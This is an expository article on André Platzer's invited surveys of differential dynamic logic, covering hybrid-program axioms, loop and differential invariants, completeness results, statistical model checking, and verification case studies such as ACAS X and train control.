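# André Platzer's invited surveys on the logic of dynamical systems

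## What the surveys are and why they ask for proof

The logic of dynamical systems is the study of how to prove statements about things that change over time, such as a car with computer-controlled speed. It belongs to computer science and mathematical logic, and its practical motive is safety. Platzer opened his 2016 survey, *Logic & Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by asking whether we can trust a computer to control physical processes. He wrote that this depends on the program and on what will happen if the computer malfunctions. Where lives are at stake, he wants more than a good record in trials, and he wrote that such systems "deserve proof as safety evidence".

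André Platzer received his doctorate from the University of Oldenburg in 2008, then taught at Carnegie Mellon University, and now works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He designed differential dynamic logic (dL), the main subject of the surveys. He and his colleagues also built the theorem provers KeYmaera and KeYmaera X, which carry out and check proofs in dL.

### One car and several kinds of change

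In a cyber-physical system, computers control physical processes. Examples include aircraft, surgical robots and a car with cruise control on a straight road. The car's state consists of its position x, velocity v and acceleration a. A dynamical system is a mathematical rule for how such a state changes. The rule takes a starting state and a length of time and returns the resulting state. Running it for t seconds and then for s more must give the same result as running it once for t + s seconds.

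The cruise-control program changes the state in steps. It reads the speed, computes, sets a new acceleration and waits for its next cycle. This makes it a discrete dynamical system, and a function that maps each state to the next describes it completely. The differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a describe the car's continuous motion, where the prime marks a rate of change. As long as a stays constant, a car that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀ is at x₀ + v₀t + ½at² after t seconds.

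A hybrid system combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion. The controller chooses between accelerating (a := A) and braking (a := −b), its choice changes the motion, and the motion changes the sensor readings on which the next choice depends. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer (2012) illustrates this with a car that follows another, keeps accelerating, brakes too late and crashes. By the time it brakes, no acceleration within the car's physical limits could prevent the collision, so the mistake came earlier. If the obstacle is a wall instead, the car must start braking at least v²/(2b) metres away, where v is its speed and b its braking rate. At 20 metres per second, that distance is 40 metres if the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. If the controller is still accelerating at that speed with 39 metres left, the car can no longer stop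 in time. Finding this error requires checking the software and the physics together.

Platzer calls a system that combines several elementary kinds of change, such as traffic, a multi-dynamical system. In 2016 he listed five kinds: discrete, continuous, nondeterministic, stochastic and adversarial. The last three are ways to model what the designer does not know. If there is good data on how often the car ahead brakes, the model can treat its braking as a random event with a known distribution (stochastic). Without data, the model can allow every choice the other driver might make (nondeterministic). If the other driver may be competing for the same gap, the model becomes a game (adversarial). The long 2012 survey also covers roads that cars enter and leave, which changes the number of variables in the model.

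Platzer claims that such systems are complex because they combine many simple effects, and that a proof can therefore deal with one effect at a time. A simpler description does not make the whole system easier to analyse, though, and he asks what "miracle" turns the simpler description into a simpler analysis. His answer is to express everything in a single compositional logic, in which the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of its parts. How good this answer is depends on the theorems about dL.

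### The surveys

*Publications by André Platzer* lists 21 invited publications from 2007 to 2024. Eleven of them trace the programme from its foundations to its latest extensions.

- 2011, Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Platzer (2011), in *Logic and Compositional Verification of Hybrid Systems*, gives specialists in verification a tutorial on the method and on KeYmaera.
- 2012, Logic in Computer Science (LICS). This is the best-known survey: Platzer (2012), in *Logics of Dynamical Systems*, explains dL and its main theorems to logicians. In the 71-page long version Platzer adds distributed and stochastic systems.
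- 2014, *Bulletin of the EATCS*, a journal for theoretical computer scientists. Platzer, in *Analog and Hybrid Computation*, offers a "light-weight introduction" to readers interested in computability, and a manifesto for studying what mixed discrete and continuous processes can compute.
- 2015, Complex Systems Engineering (ICCSE). Platzer, in *How to Prove Hybrid Systems and Why that Matters*, tells engineers in a short talk abstract how the proofs work and where they have succeeded.
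- 2016, the automated reasoning conference IJCAR. The survey that opens with the question of trust presents the field to people who work on theorem provers.
- 2018, the testing conference ITC. "Safe AI for CPS", written with Nathan Fulton, takes the subject of safe artificial intelligence in cyber-physical systems to test engineers.
- 2019, Quantitative Evaluation of Systems (QEST). "The logical path to autonomous cyber-physical systems" is for researchers who measure how systems perform.
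- 2019, in print 2020, the Marktoberdorf summer school. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives newcomers an informal introduction to his 2018 textbook.
- 2023, the ABZ conference on rigorous state-based methods. "Refinements of hybrid dynamical systems logic" is for researchers who develop systems from formal models. The journal version, by Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, covers dL and two related logics, one for refinement and one for games.
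- 2024, the FMTea workshop on teaching formal methods. "The significance of symbolic logic for scientific education" is for teachers.
- 2024, the formal methods conference ISoLA. "Intersymbolic AI" is about linking AI whose parts carry meaning, such as logic, with AI whose parts do not, such as neural networks.

The dates matter when citing the programme in a debate about artificial intelligence. Platzer's argument in the 2012 and 2016 surveys is about controllers that people write, and he does not discuss machine learning there. From 2018 on, he applies the argument to machines that learn, and by the time of the Marktoberdorf overview he could point to work that puts a learning controller inside a verified "safety sandbox".

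### From testing to proof

Platzer makes that earlier argument in the introduction to the 2012 survey, using car control as his example. The controller must never make a choice that leads to a collision at any later time. Whether a choice is safe depends on the states it can lead to, so a controller is safe only if every choice it makes is safe.

It is harder to show that a system is safe than that it is unsafe. One bad run is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and it also helps with debugging. Even an expert's suspicion is worth acting on, because it can stop a dangerous design before anyone builds it. But most dynamical systems have very many or infinitely many possible states, so a finite set of successful tests leaves almost all of them untried. Interacting features make safety even harder to establish, and in 2016 Platzer added that a system's behaviour in one circumstance can differ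 radically from its behaviour in another. Platzer therefore asks for proof. A proof has finitely many steps, each of which a computer can check, but it covers every run of the model from every permitted start.

In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Platzer describes a train-control model he encountered as a doctoral student. Its designers had picked the braking point from a few simulations, but a slightly higher speed made the trains collide.

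Infinitely many states alone do not establish the need for proof. A car at 20 metres per second and a car at 20.001 behave almost alike, so an engineer who has tested the first can reasonably draw conclusions about the second. The case for proof depends on when a finite number of tests justifies a conclusion about the cases in between.

Platzer had already worked on this with Edmund Clarke, a founder of model checking, which automatically searches a system's possible states for bad ones. In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (2007), they considered algorithms that can evaluate a system's motion and its derivatives of any order at any chosen point, to any precision, but have no access to the formula behind the motion. They proved that no such algorithm can reliably confirm safety. This holds even for a single stretch of continuous motion, for polynomials in one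 variable, and for any error the user will tolerate.

To prove this, suppose such an algorithm existed. Let time run from 0 to 1, call every value of ε or more unsafe, and run the algorithm on the function that is always 0. It must return "safe" after finitely many evaluations, say at the points x₁ to xₙ and of derivatives up to order k. The product of the factors (x − xᵢ)ᵏ⁺¹, one for each point, is a polynomial that is zero at all of these points, and so are its first k derivatives. With the right scaling, it reaches 2ε somewhere between 0 and 1. The algorithm receives the same numbers for this polynomial as for the zero function, so it again returns "safe", which is now wrong.

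The counterexample has to be steep between the test points, and a physical limit on the rate of change can rule that out. Platzer and Clarke also proved that the problem becomes solvable if the user knows a bound b on that rate, though not if the user knows only that some bound exists. Evaluations at spacing δ then differ from the true value by less than bδ plus the error of the evaluation itself. For example, a car that never exceeds 50 metres per second moves at most half a metre in a hundredth of a second, so position readings at that interval, with a margin of half a metre, cover every position in between.

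When a differential equation describes the motion, a Lipschitz constant ℓ limits how strongly the rate of change responds to a change in the state. After t seconds, two nearby starting points can end up to e^(ℓt) times as far apart. If ℓ is 1 per second, the gap can grow by a factor of about 22,000 in ten seconds, so the test points have to be correspondingly close together. Solutions of x′ = ℓx separate by exactly this factor, so no better general estimate is possible.

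In the 2011 tutorial, Platzer concluded that sound verification of hybrid systems "needs some symbolic part", because numerical evaluation alone cannot supply the bounds. This follows, but it does not rule out testing. The theorem applies to an algorithm that has only its measurements to work from. Car makers also know the top speed of their cars, and with such a bound a finite grid of tests can amount to a proof. The theorem does not favour dL either, since any method that derives sound bounds from the equations meets the requirement.

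Platzer acknowledged in 2012 that no algorithm can settle every safety question, even for very simple classes of hybrid systems. Where automation fails, he relies on designers to supply the key steps of the proof.

### Bounding the risk instead

One could also reply that certainty is too much to ask. People accept small risks every time they drive, and they can estimate how small a risk is by testing repeatedly. Platzer's own papers contain some of the best support for this reply.

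The 2007 paper contains a first version, in which Platzer and Clarke proved that if extremely steep motion is improbable among the systems an engineer might face, evaluation on finer and finer grids gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1. If a bad state lies within a distance ν of a test point that looks safe by a margin ε, the motion must have a slope of at least ε/ν somewhere between them. Such slopes become less and less likely as ν shrinks. Someone still has to justify the assumption about steepness from the design of the system.

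A more practical version is statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations of a model and infers how likely the model is to meet a requirement. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) developed a form of it in which the user sets a threshold T. After each simulation, the algorithm computes a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the results so far favour one hypothesis over the other. It stops when the factor rises above T or falls below 1/T. The method can give a wrong answer, but Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke proved that the probability of this is at most 1/T.

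They tried it on a model of the fuel control system of a petrol engine. In the model, three sensors fail at random for one second at a time, and the engine is designed to shut down if two or more are out at once. The requirement was that the fuel flow should not stay at zero for a full second within 100 seconds. With T set to 1,000 and each sensor failing every 30 seconds on average, the algorithm accepted after 44 simulations that the model meets the requirement with a probability of at least 0.9, and after 239 that the probability is at least 0.99. With more frequent faults, it rejected the 0.99 claim after 1,626 simulations, which took a little over an hour on a desktop computer. In one estimate, it put the probability at 0.9956 after 227 simulations, while an older statistical bound would have required 23,026.

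So repeated tests can support a claim about risk, a point missing from the 2012 argument. A probability of 0.9956 means that the fuel stops for a second or more in about one run in 230. That may be tolerable in an engine with failing sensors, but not as a collision rate, and showing that a risk is much smaller takes many more runs. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, an engineer needs about 4,600 runs without a failure to be 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. For one in a billion, the engineer needs 4.6 billion runs. At two and a half seconds per simulation, the time each took on the authors' computer, that is about 360 years of computing. More machines would shorten the wait, and a proof that covers every run would make these simulations unnecessary.

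The statistics also need a probability distribution to sample from. Zuliani and colleagues stress that the samples must be fair and independent. In their engine model, the throttle follows a fixed pattern, so the probability of failure is well defined. But a real driver can press the pedal at any time, so there is no single failure rate to estimate unless someone can say how likely each way of driving is. A proof about a nondeterministic model doesn't need these probabilities, because it holds for anything the driver does within the model's limits.

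A proof about the model guarantees the real car's safety only if those limits are accurate. If the real brakes are weaker than the b in the equations, the theorem about the model is still true, but the car can still crash. Platzer acknowledges in the 2015 abstract that results about a model apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A simulation has the same weakness because it runs the same kind of model. A test drive uses the real car, so a manufacturer with a complete proof would still need the test track.

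## What the logic can prove

To prove something about a car, Platzer first models it as a hybrid program, which can combine differential equations with ordinary program statements. The table shows the six operators and the main axiom for each. In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "implies", ↔ means "exactly when" and ∀ means "for all".

| Program | What a run does | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
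| x := e | sets x to the value of e | [x := e]P(x) ↔ P(e) |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true; otherwise there is no run | [?Q]P ↔ (Q → P) |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the equation for any length of time while Q stays true | without Q, and with solution y: [x′ = f(x)]P(x) ↔ ∀t ≥ 0 [x := y(t)]P(x) |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β | [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P |
| α; β | runs α, then β | [α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including none | [α∗]P ↔ P ∧ [α][α∗]P |

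The formula [α]B is true in a state if B holds after every run of α from that state. The formula ⟨α⟩B is true if B holds after at least one run, so ⟨α⟩B means the same as ¬[α]¬B. If B describes a crash, ⟨α⟩B means that a crash is possible. The operators also nest, so [α]⟨β⟩B means that after every run of α, some run of β can still reach a state where B holds.

Using an axiom from left to right replaces a claim about a program with claims about its parts. If a controller may either accelerate or brake, the axiom for choice splits the proof into one for accelerating and one for braking. For a program that runs α and then β, the axiom for sequence reduces the proof to showing that [β]P holds after every run of α. In Hoare logic, the classic logic of ordinary programs, someone has to find a condition that holds between the two steps, but in dL [β]P serves as that condition.

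Loops are harder because their axiom unrolls only one iteration and leaves the loop in place, so unrolling alone never finishes. A proof about unlimited repetition uses induction instead. If J → [α]J holds in every state, then so does J → [α∗]J. The property J, called a loop invariant, must hold at the start and imply the safety condition. Finding it usually takes some insight into the design.

### A car before a stop line

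In the 2012 survey, Platzer uses a car that brakes at rate b before a stop line at m. His first attempt at a safety formula assumes only that the car starts before the line and is not rolling backwards:

v ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ m → [a := −b; x′ = v, v′ = a] x ≤ m

This is false if the car is too fast, and the attempted proof yields the missing condition. The sequence axiom separates the assignment from the motion, and the solution of the equations then replaces the motion. Substitution leaves the requirement that −bt²/2 + vt + x ≤ m for all t ≥ 0.

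This is a statement of real arithmetic, with no program left in it. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such statement by turning it into an equivalent one without "for all t". Here "for all t" can also be removed by hand. The left side is largest at t = v/b, when the car has stopped at x + v²/(2b), so the car stays before the line exactly when v² ≤ 2b(m − x). For the earlier car, with b = 5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the line must again be at least 40 metres away.

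In the long version of the survey, Platzer proves that the condition holds if and only if braking at rate b will keep the car behind the line. A car's computer can easily test the condition on the present state, without checking every future state.

A useful controller must sometimes accelerate too. The long version gives it a clock t and a longest reaction time ε:

(((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε)∗

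In each round, the controller may accelerate at A if the test χ succeeds, and it may always brake. The car then moves for at most ε seconds before the next decision. So χ has to guarantee that the car could accelerate for the full ε seconds and still stop in time. By then it has covered vε + Aε²/2 and reached the speed v + Aε, from which it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and multiplying by 2b gives the condition

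2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

(The long survey prints x − m on the left, which is a sign error.) With A = 2 and ε = 0.5, a car at 20 metres per second covers 10.25 metres while it speeds up to 21, then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The total is 54.35 metres, so the controller must stop accelerating 14.35 metres earlier than if it allowed only for the braking distance from 20 metres per second.

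The loop invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), the condition under which the car can still brake in time. It implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative. Braking preserves it, and χ ensures that accelerating for up to ε seconds does too. By induction, the car never crosses the line, however many times the loop runs and whichever permitted action the controller takes each time.

The loop in the short survey has no clock, so after each decision the car can keep its acceleration for any length of time, as long as it does not roll backwards. If A is positive, a single permitted acceleration can carry the car past any stop line. The test χ can prevent this only if it always fails, because the controller cannot act again until the motion ends. The short survey offers v ≤ 20 as a simple guess for χ, but calls it insufficient for most purposes and refers to Platzer's 2010 book for better models.

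A car that never moves would also satisfy the safety formula. The long survey therefore adds a formula with ⟨⟩ to express that the car can pass any given point if the stop line is far enough away.

### Simpler models and opposing players

The reaction time complicates the arithmetic. An event-triggered model, in which the motion pauses at the moment the car has to brake, would be easier to verify. No real controller can follow that model exactly, since it would have to read its sensors continuously. In their 2016 paper *Differential Refinement Logic*, Loos and Platzer add a formula α ≤ β for such cases, which is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. If an engineer proves the event-triggered model safe and shows that the time-triggered model refines it, then the time-triggered model is safe too.

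Comparing the two models piece by piece fails because half a second of arbitrary motion can overshoot the braking point. The time-triggered model's motion stays within the event-triggered model's limits only if the controller has chosen its acceleration cautiously enough. The rule for sequences allows for this because it requires the second parts to match only after runs of the first part. Possibility carries over in the opposite direction, so if the time-triggered car can reach a goal, the event-triggered car can too, but the reverse may not hold.

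Another extension, differential game logic, lets two opposing players make the choices. In the 2025 article, Platzer considers a car that sets its acceleration to A or −b once and then moves for any length of time. If nobody knows which it will pick, both settings must be safe, so his formula assumes that A is negative too. In differential game logic, [α]B means that one player, Demon, has a strategy that ensures B whatever the other player, Angel, does. If Demon picks the acceleration and Angel decides how long the car moves, Demon can brake, so the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) with b > 0 is enough, whatever A is.

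Most, but not all, of the axioms carry over to games. In a hybrid system, if some run reaches "P or Q", then some run reaches P or some run reaches Q. In a game, a player may be able to force "P or Q" while the opponent decides which of the two holds.

### Motion without a solution

The car proof relies on a solution that is a polynomial in t. Most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down, and others have solutions that can't be expressed in decidable arithmetic. For example, the equations x′ = −y and y′ = x describe a point moving in a circle, and their solutions involve sines and cosines. But we can prove that the point stays at the same distance from the centre without using those solutions, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2x·(−y) + 2y·x = 0.

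This is the simplest kind of differential invariant. The same argument works for the braking car. The quantity v² + 2bx changes at the rate 2v·(−b) + 2b·v = 0, so braking does not change the margin in the loop invariant. An inequality e ≥ 0 that holds at the start continues to hold if the rate of change of e is never negative within the limits on the motion.

The method resembles induction on loops, but a loop proof may assume that the property holds before each round, whereas assuming it while checking the rate of change can give a wrong result. For example, the property x² ≤ 0 is true at the start if x begins at 0 and follows x′ = 1. The rate of change of x² is 2x, which is zero as long as x² ≤ 0 holds. The property would therefore seem to last forever, yet x leaves 0 at once.

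Sometimes a proof needs an extra fact about the motion, and a differential cut supplies it. Suppose that a car starts with velocity v ≥ 0 and accelerates at A ≥ 0, and the claim is that its position x never falls behind its starting point. Position changes at rate v, and the rule alone does not exclude negative v. The proof therefore first shows that v stays nonnegative, because v changes at rate A, and then adds v ≥ 0 to the limits on the motion. This excludes no real run, and the claim about x now follows.

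Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary logic can do without such intermediate lemmas, although proofs may become longer. In *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011), Platzer showed that some properties of differential equations, however, can be proved only with differential cuts.

Even cuts are not always enough. Under x′ = −x, a positive x shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so x > 0 is an invariant. The simple rule cannot prove this because the rate of x is negative. The proof instead adds an auxiliary variable y with y′ = y/2, which starts at 1/√x so that xy² = 1. The rate of xy² is −x·y² + 2xy·(y/2) = 0, so the product remains 1 and x must remain positive. The new variable has no physical meaning, and it cannot make the original motion end early because its equation has a solution for all time. Platzer proved that auxiliary variables, like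 cuts, make more properties provable, even when cuts are already available.

In the 2025 article, Platzer reports a much stronger result. For polynomial differential equations, the axioms of dL prove every true invariant stated in real arithmetic and refute every false one. A computer can therefore decide whether a proposed invariant is correct, but someone still has to propose one that also implies safety.

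### How far to trust a proof

Soundness is easier to ensure in a logic than in a large numerical program, because a proof combines a small number of axioms and rules. If each axiom and rule is correct, every result is correct, however long the proof. KeYmaera X is built this way, so users have to trust only a few thousand lines of its code. It stores each axiom as a single formula and uses one general substitution procedure to produce all the specific cases.

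Researchers have also checked the soundness of this calculus in Isabelle and Coq, two general-purpose proof checkers. The core's own code could still contain a mistake, as could Mathematica or Z3, the outside programs that decide its real arithmetic. Verified procedures for that arithmetic exist, but they cannot yet match those programs on polynomials of high degree.

This strictness seems to help catch errors. When Platzer and his colleagues derived other researchers' methods from the dL axioms, they found mistakes in published rules for proving that a motion reaches its goal. They also found errors in published Lyapunov functions, which are meant to show that a system is stable.

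### What completeness means

Sound axioms may still be too weak to prove every true formula. The axioms of dL cannot prove them all, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no sound mechanical method proves every truth about the natural numbers. Both the discrete and the continuous parts of dL can express those numbers. In a discrete program, a loop that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 reaches exactly the natural numbers. In continuous motion, a point moving around a circle crosses an axis at regular intervals, so a clock can count the crossings.

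Platzer's two completeness theorems are therefore relative:

- Given all true formulas about differential equations, the dL axioms can derive every true dL formula.
- Given all true formulas about discrete programs, they can derive every true dL formula as well.

The reduction to discrete programs replaces smooth motion with many small steps and accounts for the error. Platzer sums up the results as "hybrid = continuous = discrete", which is a claim about provability. In principle, proving properties of a car that mixes decisions with motion is no harder than proving properties of motion or computation alone.

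This partly explains what turns a simpler description into a simpler analysis. Taking a system apart never makes a true property unprovable. But the theorems assume access to a set of truths that no computer can generate in full, so they provide no decision procedure. They don't guarantee speed either, and Platzer left open which decompositions are efficient. He calls completeness the theoretical justification for his multi-dynamical approach. That is fair if the aim is to show that decomposition can always work, but only case studies can show whether it makes the analysis of a particular aircraft manageable.

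Completeness of this kind extends to games and to systems that run in parallel. According to *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024), properties of parallel hybrid systems are provable to exactly the same extent as properties of hybrid, continuous or discrete systems. *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023) contains both kinds of relative completeness theorem for a rival calculus outside Platzer's family of logics, so these theorems are not a reason to prefer dL to that calculus.

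### The automatic alternative

The main alternative to proof is reachability analysis, a form of model checking for hybrid systems. A program starts with a set of initial states, computes a region that encloses every state the system can reach in a short time, and repeats from that region. If no region contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. Some tools, such as SpaceEx, also draw the regions, so an engineer can see which states the system might reach.

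In the 2025 article, Platzer writes that this approach is fairly automatic, but that users have to choose step sizes and time limits by hand, and that useful results typically require a small starting region and a fixed, finite period. The car proof instead covers every speed, braking rate and reaction time at once, for an unlimited number of decisions. It also gives the formula for the safe distance, but a person had to find the invariant. Platzer is comparing his own method with its competitors, and he does not measure how long each takes on the same problems.

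Replying to critics of theorem proving in 2012, Platzer argued that the advantages of model checkers, which need less human help and produce counterexamples, shrink for hybrid systems because no algorithm can confirm every safe system or expose every unsafe one. A search of all states may never finish, so tools have to approximate, and a reported counterexample may result from the approximation. He also considers human guidance an advantage of theorem proving, since designers often know why their system is safe.

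The reply shows that no tool can be automatic for every hybrid system. But proof is not necessarily the better choice for a specific system over the next ten seconds, because an enclosure may answer the question without human help. Human guidance also helps only if someone understands the design well enough to give it.

Newer results have narrowed the gap between the two approaches. In *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems*, Platzer and Qian (2024) proved completeness for bounded, open properties of polynomial differential equations over a limited period, with starting values from a closed and bounded range. A property is open if a small enough disturbance leaves it true. Suppose a car starts braking at 20 metres per second and stops after 40 metres. Stopping short of a line 41 metres away is then an open property, but stopping exactly at a line 40 metres away is not, because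 any extra speed would take the car over it. Platzer and Qian also give a procedure that produces symbolic proofs that a numerical solution is accurate to within a stated error, so a numerical calculation can become part of a dL proof.

In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) extend the idea to whole hybrid systems. They require strict inequalities (>) in what a formula claims and weak ones (≥) in what it assumes. This restriction matters little in practice, since no sensor can confirm that a distance is exactly zero. They prove that, for such formulas, every true claim that a system can reach a given condition has a proof in dL. The theorem does not rely on assuming unprovable truths, and it does not limit the length of the run or the number of repetitions.

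The proof works because a strict target leaves room for error. If the system can reach the target, it can reach a state with a small margin on every side, so a finite number of short straight steps of size h comes close enough. Bounds on the speed of the motion and on how strongly it responds to changes in the state limit the error each step adds. The rest is real arithmetic, which Tarski's result covers.

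This result weakens the 2012 reply about undecidability because it shows that part of the difficulty came from requiring exactness at boundaries. Other researchers had already used this fact by allowing their algorithms a small error δ, but Abou El Wafa and Platzer keep the exact meaning of the formulas.

Their theorem helps most with finding faults. If a controller can crash, and the model and the crash condition meet the strictness rules, a systematic search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of ⟨α⟩ crash. If no crash is possible, the search may never end. The theorem doesn't cover the car's safety formula, which has [ ] around a loop, and Abou El Wafa and Platzer explain why no extension can cover all such formulas. The program x := 0; (x := x + 1)∗ can reach every natural number, so putting [ ] around it expresses "for all natural numbers", and no proof system is complete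 for claims of that kind. Someone therefore has to find the invariant to prove safety over unlimited time, and Platzer's group now also uses language models in the search.

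## Verified designs and the gap between model and machine

Platzer's surveys cite applications as evidence that dL can handle real designs. The most substantial is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to warn pilots of an imminent collision. Its designers did not build it with proof in mind, so Platzer and his colleagues had to work with the existing design.

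### Safe regions for ACAS X

ACAS X is a redesign of TCAS, the warning system that large passenger aircraft must carry. If another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an instruction about vertical speed, called an advisory. The advisory may be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, or not to climb, but it is never to turn. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (about 150 and 30 metres).

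The advisories come from a huge table of scores. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer optimised the scores, first to minimise the chance of a near collision and second to disturb pilots as little as possible. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between entries and picks the advisory with the best score. Nobody can prove that this prevents every near collision, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

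In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues asked when each advisory is safe. Suppose a pilot in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second every second. The aircraft then reaches the required speed within 3.1 seconds, after climbing 39 feet, and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. At that point, a level intruder that started at the same height must still be more than 500 feet away. If the two aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second and the pilot reacts at once, the advisory is safe when they start at least about 6,050 feet apart.

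The general condition leaves speeds, accelerations and distances as symbols, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X. A second version of the condition adds the pilot's reaction time, during which the aircraft may accelerate the wrong way. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that if every advisory meets its condition and the pilot complies, no near collision occurs in the model. This holds for any number of successive advisories, and for pilots who climb harder than required.

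The team needed the condition in two forms. The first refers to every future moment of the flight, which suits the proof. The second consists of inequalities about the present state, which a computer can check quickly. Tarski's method could in principle derive the second from the first, but with 18 variables it would have taken too long, so they worked out the inequalities from the geometry and proved the two forms equivalent.

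### Comparing the theorem with the actual advisories

The researchers could now look up the advisory at each point of the ACAS X table and test it against the inequalities. They counted a disagreement wherever the advisory failed but another available advisory would have passed. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had published a first comparison earlier in 2015, for head-on encounters only. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) added a more lenient test, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision.

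| Version of ACAS X and test | Points in the comparison | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on, immediate reaction | 4,461,600 | 32,782 |
| Run 13, immediate reaction | 648.6 billion | 15.64 billion (2.4%) |
| Run 13, 3-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.16 billion (2.3%) |
| Run 13, later correction allowed | 648.6 billion | 31.6 to 898.7 million |

In the first comparison, another 11,524 points failed because no advisory could help. Together, the failures make up about 1% of the points (the paper gives 1.2%). For run 13, the remaining 97.7% also includes points where no advisory passes, so not all of those points are provably safe.

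The lenient test matters because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. The strict test rejects such an advisory even if the system would correct it in time. Allowing one correction cut the disagreements to between 0.005% and 0.14% of the points, depending on how fast the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft may accelerate. The comparison for all 16 combinations of these assumptions took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers.

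These percentages are not accident rates, because the designers spaced the points more closely where they expected danger, and real flights do not reach all points equally often. The conditions are sufficient for safety but sometimes stricter than necessary, so a disagreement does not necessarily indicate danger.

Some disagreements did expose faults. In one case from 2015, an ACAS X advisory turns a safe crossing into a near collision. An aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb, and the aircraft levels off after gaining 155 feet. When the two meet, about 22 seconds after the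 start, the intruder has descended to within 67 feet of the aircraft's height.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the ACAS X developers began improving them. This is good evidence that the method can influence an industrial design, but weaker evidence that only a proof could have done so, because the FAA's developers had independently found a very similar fault by simulation, also involving a "do not climb" advisory.

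The comparison also covered less than the theorem. It used only the points stored in the table, and interpolation between them can select an advisory that is best at none of the surrounding points. It also assumed perfect measurements and ignored the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The test is still unusually powerful because, by the theorem, a single calculation at each point covers every flight path that the model allows from there.

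### An intruder that manoeuvres

All these results assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes part of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game. The pilot chooses an acceleration first, and the intruder may then change its own any number of times. ACAS X measures the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to allow for the worst accelerations the intruder could choose.

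Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c. If the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity plus c, the aircraft still move apart with a relative acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, whatever the intruder does, so the original safe region remains valid. The pilot's aircraft must be capable of this acceleration, so the theorem does not cover an intruder that can outmanoeuvre it.

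In the earlier model, every response that complied with the advisory was safe, whereas the game guarantees only that a safe response exists, and the pilot has to choose it. A pilot who accelerates at only a quarter of gravity, the minimum the FAA assumes, may not escape an intruder that accelerates in the same direction.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven models safe. In one, the intruder controls the horizontal closing speed but cannot turn around and chase the other aircraft. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table.

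Their figures also give some idea of how much work decomposition saves. The simplest proof took 163 steps, and KeYmaera X checked it in 18 seconds. The longest, which allows for later corrections, took 3,402 steps and half an hour. Splitting the system into parts made these proofs possible, but much of the effort still went into simplifying the arithmetic by hand, because Mathematica could not handle it otherwise.

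### Trains, curved flight and surgery

The European Train Control System allows a train to travel up to a certain point, and the train must be able to stop before it. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that the protocol prevents collisions and still lets trains make progress. They also proved that their conditions on the system's parameters are exact, as v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is for the car, so weaker conditions would not be enough and stricter ones would restrict trains needlessly. The proofs also allow for controllers that read their sensors only at intervals, and for disturbances such as wind and friction.

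Platzer and Clarke studied a roundabout manoeuvre, in which aircraft avoid each other by flying part of the way around a circle. The aircraft *Case Study* on Symbolaris, Platzer's website, calls their version "fully flyable", meaning that it follows curves real aircraft can fly. They verified the parts separately and combined the results. They designed the manoeuvre themselves, whereas other engineers designed ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues draw the same distinction when they contrast their work with earlier studies of "hypothetical safe-by-design systems".

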